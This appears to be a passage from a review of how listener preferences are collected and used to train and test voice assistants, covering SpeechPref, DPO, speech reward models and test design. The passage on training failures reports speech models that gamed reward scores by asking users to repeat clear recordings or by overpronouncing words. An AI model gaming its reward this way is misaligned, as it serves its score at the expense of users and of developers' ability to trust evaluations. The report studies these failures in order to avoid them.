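These models were from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), Miller, Chandra and Saligrama recorded the same user message in two emotional tones and wrote a suitable reply for each. A judge heard one recording and had to choose the reply that fitted it. Most models scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 65% when prompted to attend to emotion, about the same as the typical person (63%). In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated,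 the typical person scored 90% and no model exceeded 55%.

Yet Gemini 3 Pro scored 91% on the short messages when it was given both recordings and had to match them to the two replies. It could detect the difference but often did not use it in ordinary judgements. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) reports the same pattern in voice assistants. Four systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four ended the call in every run, although three could reliably identify the distress when asked directly.

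Both experiments concern the user's voice, but a judge of spoken answers also has to hear the assistant's. For text-to-speech, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges agreed with listeners more on questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a voice had read a number correctly, than on expressive qualities.

AI judges respond to sound to some extent. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played five AI judges of speech quality the same clip at two volumes. On average, the judges favoured the louder version 58% of the time, counting ties as half, and human listeners did so 61% of the time. The judges also favoured happy delivery over neutral 53% of the time, while people did so 41% of the time.

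The researchers then compared pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one worded more richly than the other. The AI judges favoured the richer sentence 71% of the time. People favoured it 55% of the time, which could be chance. The judges did not favour clips made longer by adding silence or repeating the plain sentence, so they were responding to the wording rather than the length. These judges were supposed to rate how speech sounds, not how good an answer is. But if judges of spoken answers have the same preference, training a voice assistant on their scores could make its answers wordier than listeners want.

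## How to collect listeners' preferences and train on them

A developer who needs preference data for a voice assistant can take an existing text dataset, convert the responses to audio with text-to-speech, and keep the readers' labels. Broukhim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most preference training for speech relies on text datasets converted to audio, though they gave no figure. A 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues shows that there were few alternatives. Of the 30 papers it found on preference learning in audio, half are about recognising emotions. Only seven compared audio clips directly, and those clips were music, soundscapes, emotional speech or samples of sound quality, not answers to questions. Two papers on speech models compared answers, but in writing.

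Converting a text dataset to speech saves the cost of new raters, but it assumes that listeners would pick the same winners as readers and that the responses can be spoken. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4's ordinary answers contained an average of 35 characters that cannot be spoken, such as brackets and asterisks. A text-to-speech program has to skip these or read them out, and either way listeners miss the layout, which may be partly why readers preferred an answer.

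The assumption matters less if a developer converts only the prompts to speech. When a model takes spoken questions but answers on a screen, people still read its answers, so readers' labels are the right ones.

### Labels from people who only listened

Cho and colleagues built SpeechPref, a dataset of more than 20,000 pairs of responses that annotators could hear but not see. The prompts came from the same public collection as those in the researchers' survey of readers and listeners. Each prompt had 37 possible sources of responses. One was the original human-written response, and the other 36 were combinations of three language models, four instructions and three settings for how random the wording should be. As a result, the pairs varied widely in length and style.

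The simplest instruction told the model only that it was a helpful voice assistant. The most detailed one drew on advice given to radio journalists: give each idea its own sentence, put the subject early, and avoid tongue twisters, hyphenated adjectives and too many names and numbers. It also ruled out lists and brackets. If an answer needed many steps, the model had to give the first three to five and ask whether the user was ready for more. Under these rules, the answer about boiling eggs might become: "Boil a large egg for six minutes if you like it soft, or eleven if you like it hard. Then put it in cold water."

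Annotators heard the prompt and both responses in full, in random order, before they could choose. They then rated how much better their choice was, from "negligibly" (counted as a tie) to "significantly", and gave a short reason. Each of the 71 annotators first had to label ten pairs that the researchers had also labelled. Those who disagreed too often got feedback and tried again. This probably kept out careless annotators, but it may also have taught the others the researchers' idea of good speech.

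The researchers used SpeechPref to train two small open models, Falcon and OLMo, in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) requires a reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a series of small updates makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, by reducing this loss:

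loss = −log σ(β [log(p(c) / p₀(c)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r))])

Here c is the chosen response, r is the rejected one, p is the probability that the model now gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The formula is the pairwise loss for a reward model, with β times the change in a response's log-probability replacing the score that the reward model would assign. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

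### What the training achieved

Combining DPO with the detailed instruction and a few example answers worked best. Listeners preferred the resulting answers to the original model's, or called a tie, in 76.2% of comparisons on average. Counting ties inflates this figure. If two equally good models tied a third of the time, each would be "preferred or tied" in 67% of comparisons. Wins minus losses is a fairer measure, and every method Cho and colleagues tested against the original models beat them on it, by 13.5 to 56.7 percentage points.

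Much of the gain came from the instruction and examples. Adding DPO to them produced a further lead of 19 points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 prompts, so the lead for Falcon could easily be due to chance. PPO did about as well as DPO but was harder to use. The versions with the highest reward scores sometimes produced nonsense or repeated one pattern, so the researchers had to read sample answers to find a good version.

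The 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues describes similar failures in other speech models. One model got high scores by asking users to repeat themselves, even when the recording was clear. Another spoke slowly and overpronounced its words, which made its speech easier to transcribe but less natural. Listeners therefore need to judge the trained assistant as well as supply the labels for training it.

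Shorter answers explain part of the improvement that Cho and colleagues found. The detailed instruction cut GPT-4's answers from an average of 182 words to 37, and with such instructions, listeners preferred the new answers or called a tie 88.3% of the time. The combined method cut OLMo's answers from 211 words to 96 but lengthened Falcon's from 45 to 51. Listeners still preferred Falcon's longer answers, which scored as more readable on a standard formula.

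Falcon's answers could also be too brief. When a user asked which country had once ruled Goa, Falcon's answer was only "Portugal", and it lost to a longer answer from GPT-4 that added some background.

When listeners preferred the trained Falcon to the version with only the instruction and examples, the most common reason (37%) was a better follow-up question, such as "Would you like to know more?" The models may have copied this habit from the researchers' example answers, which contained many such questions. Listeners might tire of a follow-up question after every answer, but the experiment tested only single exchanges. A follow-up question could also win listeners over without improving the answer. In one case, both versions said, probably wrongly, that a railway company helps to maintain a Japanese expressway, and the version with a follow-up question won.

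Nobody read the adapted answers in the experiment, so we can't tell from the published results whether the training improved the answers in general or only for speech. Many readers might also prefer a plain 37-word answer to a 182-word one. Suppose 75% of listeners prefer the adapted answers. If 75% of readers do too, the improvement is general, and the company should also use these answers in its chatbot. If only 40% of readers do, the improvement is specific to speech.

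### Carrying the labels into Japanese

In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reused SpeechPref to train a model that takes in speech and writes replies for TTS to read aloud. Spoken and written Japanese differ in their verb endings and sentence structure, so a correct written answer can sound stiff or even rude when spoken. The researchers translated SpeechPref and kept its labels, which assumes that preferences between spoken English answers also hold for their Japanese translations.

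The researchers also made pairs without listeners. Their model wrote several answers to each prompt, and an AI model scored how well each would suit speech, from 0 to 100. They used the top answer only if it scored at least 90, and paired it with one that scored less than two-thirds as much. This gives clear contrasts for training but leaves out close pairs, where listeners' preferences are hardest to guess.

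The table shows results from training with DPO combined with ordinary training on the preferred answers. The spoken instruction was for the model to reply in a conversational style.

| Version of the model | Spoken-style test, out of 5 | Written-style test, out of 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.91 | 3.97 | 326 |
| Original with spoken instruction | 2.94 | – | 66 |
| Trained | 2.97 | 3.78 | 302 |
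| Trained with spoken instruction | 3.44 | – | 78 |

The instruction alone made answers 80% shorter but hardly raised the score, so brevity was not enough here either. However, the test had only 34 questions, and an AI judge scored the answers by reading them. An accurate answer earned 3 points in written style and 4 in natural spoken style, so a model could gain points by matching the researchers' definition of spoken style. A native speaker listened to the test's reference answers and corrected them, but the researchers do not report any listening test of the model's own answers.

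Training lowered the score on the written-style test by 5%, which may mean that the model lost some general ability. The drop could also be chance, since the test has 36 questions, or conversational answers may score lower on this test. The size of the drop depended on which parts of the model the researchers adjusted. Retraining the top four layers, instead of selected weights throughout the model, lowered the score to 3.61. The researchers did not run the written-style test with the spoken instruction, so the drop for the best version is unknown.

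### What other speech reward models learn from

Several recent reward models for speech use people's judgements of audio, but mainly to learn how speech should sound. For *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) collected 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic conversations, covering qualities such as pace, intonation and whether the emotion suited the context. An average of 6.8 people rated each clip in the main set. When the researchers randomly split each clip's raters into two groups, the groups' average ratings of how human the speech sounded correlated at 0.53.

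The paper treats 0.53, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of its raters, as the highest correlation with human ratings that a model could reach. That limit is too low, because the full group's average is more reliable than either half's. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a perfect model's scores would correlate with the full group's average at about 0.83, so a developer who stopped improving a reward model at 0.53 would stop too soon.

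*M5-TTS* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of speech clips that people had compared. When the researchers swapped the order of the clips in 311 pairs, the model's judgment of naturalness changed for 7.4% of them. Order can therefore affect a reward model's scores as well as listeners' choices, and running each comparison in both orders is an easy way to check for this. *REAL* (2026), which evaluates how lifelike Chinese speech sounds, uses pairs from a public dataset and adds evidence about each clip written by AI models.

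Other projects use automatic labels so that they need fewer listeners. Gemini labeled the pairs for *UniSRM*, and people listened to some of them and discarded those where they disagreed with Gemini. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes cases in which human and AI preferences differ. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), automatic measures of sound quality and intelligibility determined which of two recordings was labeled as better. Both recordings had the same words, so these labels cannot show which wording listeners prefer.

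*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares different wordings but uses fixed rules to pick the winner. A casual rewrite with fillers and broken-off sentences always beats the written-style original, and a recording of real people always beats a synthetic copy. These rules make sense for imitating human conversation but are less suitable for an assistant, since someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not want to hear "um" before the answer.

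*WavReward* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2025) covers both content and delivery. Responses with irrelevant or incorrect content got 1 point, good content in the wrong tone got 3, and good content in the right tone got 5. Five experts then checked the 30,000 samples and adjusted the scores. The faults were deliberate and mostly obvious, so the data can help a model recognise a bad answer but give little evidence of which of two good answers people would rather hear. Of these datasets, only SpeechPref is built from listeners' own choices between differently worded answers.

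### How a cut-off can erase listeners' preferences

Listeners' labels can still mislead a developer who processes them with rules made for readers. One such rule discards weak preferences because they are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of written answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on pairs that someone had called "much better". The 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues reports that requiring a wider gap between ratings also made labels more reliable in research on emotion, but left less data. In one study with a five-point scale, requiring a gap of more than two points made the model worse.

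Suppose a developer collects scores out of 100 and keeps a declared winner only if the gap in scores is at least 34 points. In the main experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, the median gap was 34 for readers and 20 for listeners, so this rule would keep about half of the readers' winners and fewer than half of the listeners'. If the listeners' gaps follow an exponential distribution, which roughly fits their mean of 27.9 and median of 20, the rule would keep about 30% of their winners.

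If the developer drops the rest, each remaining label takes about two and a half minutes of a reader's time or seven and a half minutes of a listener's, based on the average times in that experiment. A reward model trained on both groups' labels would also fit readers' preferences more closely, because readers would supply over 60% of the labels.

Calling the smaller gaps ties is worse, because it can train the reward model against the listener's choice. Say a listener scores A at 80 and B at 60 and chooses A. The reward model already scores A one point higher than B, so it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. With the correct label, the target is 100%, and training widens the difference between the model's two scores. With a tie, the target is 50%, and training narrows it. The two updates are about equally strong, since 73% is 27 points from one target and 23 from the other.

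The simplest solution is to ask listeners which response they prefer. If only scores are available, a cut-off of 20 for the gap between two responses' scores would keep about half of the listeners' winners, as 34 does for readers. But keeping the same share from each group does not guarantee that the two sets of preferences are equally reliable. A better method is to have some people in each group judge the same pairs again, then find the gap above which they usually choose the same response. Broukhim and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each way of presenting the speech, because a more expressive voice and a conversation in two voices both produced wider gaps.

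### Testing a new version of a voice assistant

To test whether a new version of a voice assistant is better than the current one, a company should have listeners hear the answers as users will, in the product's own voice and at its normal speed, with a screen only if the product has one. Listeners should also hear the earlier conversation, with different voices for the user and the assistant. The prompts should include follow-up requests and questions that need long answers, because a test with only short factual questions could miss the cases where listening matters most.

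A second group, drawn at random from the same pool as the listeners, should read the same answers. If both groups prefer the new version, its wording is probably better whether heard or read. If only the readers prefer it, the company has improved its chatbot but not its voice assistant. If the model generates speech directly, a third group could hear a neutral text-to-speech voice read a transcript of the answers. Comparing that group with the readers shows the effect of listening, and comparing it with the people who heard the original speech shows the effect of the model's delivery.

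Listeners should rate content and delivery separately, so that the company knows whether to change the words or the voice. Listeners who like the voice may still rate the content higher, so the same voice should read both versions of a response. The company should then repeat the test with at least two other voices to see whether the result depends on the first one. It should vary the new voices' speed and expressiveness independently, for instance by playing an expressive voice at two speeds.

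Half the listeners for each pair should hear the current version first, and half should hear the new one first. Random order alone works less well when each pair has only one listener, because it spreads the order bias across the data without removing it from any single label. It is best to collect both simple choices and scores on a continuous scale. A developer who records the order can estimate the average bias from either. Broukhim and colleagues think developers cannot correct choices for order afterwards, and they recommend scores for that reason. Scores also show which pairs are close enough for the bias to change the winner, and they let the developer reconsider the cut-off later.

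Before concluding that readers and listeners disagree, the company should measure the noise floor of each group, using groups of the same size in every comparison. It should also use more than the main experiment's 100 prompts. With 400, the 95% confidence interval for agreement near 50% would extend about five percentage points either way instead of ten.

Finally, the test should measure whether people catch mistakes. Some listeners and readers should get a mix of correct answers and plausible wrong ones, decide whether to accept each, and earn money for good decisions, as in the experiment by González and colleagues. The company should report how many wrong answers people accept separately from how many correct ones they reject. Otherwise, a version that makes people believe everything could look as good as one that helps them judge. Listeners could also prefer the new version even though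 it leads them to accept more mistakes, so this part of the test can change the conclusion about which version is better.

### What listening costs

Broukhim and colleagues paid raters $12 an hour. Listeners took an average of 136 seconds per pair and readers took 79, so one judgement costs about 45 cents from a listener and 26 cents from a reader, before any fees. The table applies these figures to a test of 400 pairs and to a training set as large as SpeechPref.

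| Task | Listeners | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Test of 400 pairs, nine people per pair | $1,600 | $950 |
| The same test with three voices | $4,900 | – |
| 20,000 training pairs, one person per pair | $9,100 | $5,300 |
| 20,000 training pairs, three people per pair | $27,200 | $15,800 |

A company that develops voice assistants can easily afford the test. The training data cost more, and longer answers than those in the experiment would take more time. Speeding up the clips would save money, but listeners would then judge something that users never hear.

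A developer may also need fewer pairs than expected. The 2025 review by Broukhim and colleagues cites a speech project in which 250,000 pairs worked no better than 50,000. But those pairs contrasted real speech with synthetic speech, and learning what people want from an answer may take more data.

### Where readers' labels may be enough

Existing text data are still useful for training a voice assistant to give correct answers, because an answer's truth doesn't depend on whether people hear it or read it. This holds only if the raters checked the facts rather than simply choosing the answer they liked. Readers may even label factual correctness better than listeners, because they can check a claim against its evidence more easily, and they also cost less. In the test by González and colleagues, readers made better decisions than listeners when the evidence was a paragraph long.

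A correct answer can still leave a listener with the wrong idea. Someone may hear "fifteen" as "fifty", or forget an exception that came at the start of a long explanation. Readers' labels would not reveal either problem. A sensible approach is to use readers, or automatic checks against reliable sources, to reject incorrect answers first, and then let listeners choose among the correct ones. If a developer instead added the scores for correctness and listener preference together, a wrong answer could win because listeners found it more pleasant.

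Broukhim and colleagues suggest that giving extra weight to listeners' labels in the combined data might reduce a reward model's length bias, because listeners favoured longer responses less than readers did. They call the idea speculative, and the difference was small and varied with the voice.

A developer could use SpeechPref to test whether listeners' labels are worth the extra money. Readers would label the same 20,000 pairs, and the developer would train one reward model on each set of labels. If both models predicted new listeners' choices equally well, readers' cheaper labels would be enough. The comparison should report results for factual questions separately, because readers' labels are most likely to match listeners' preferences on those questions.
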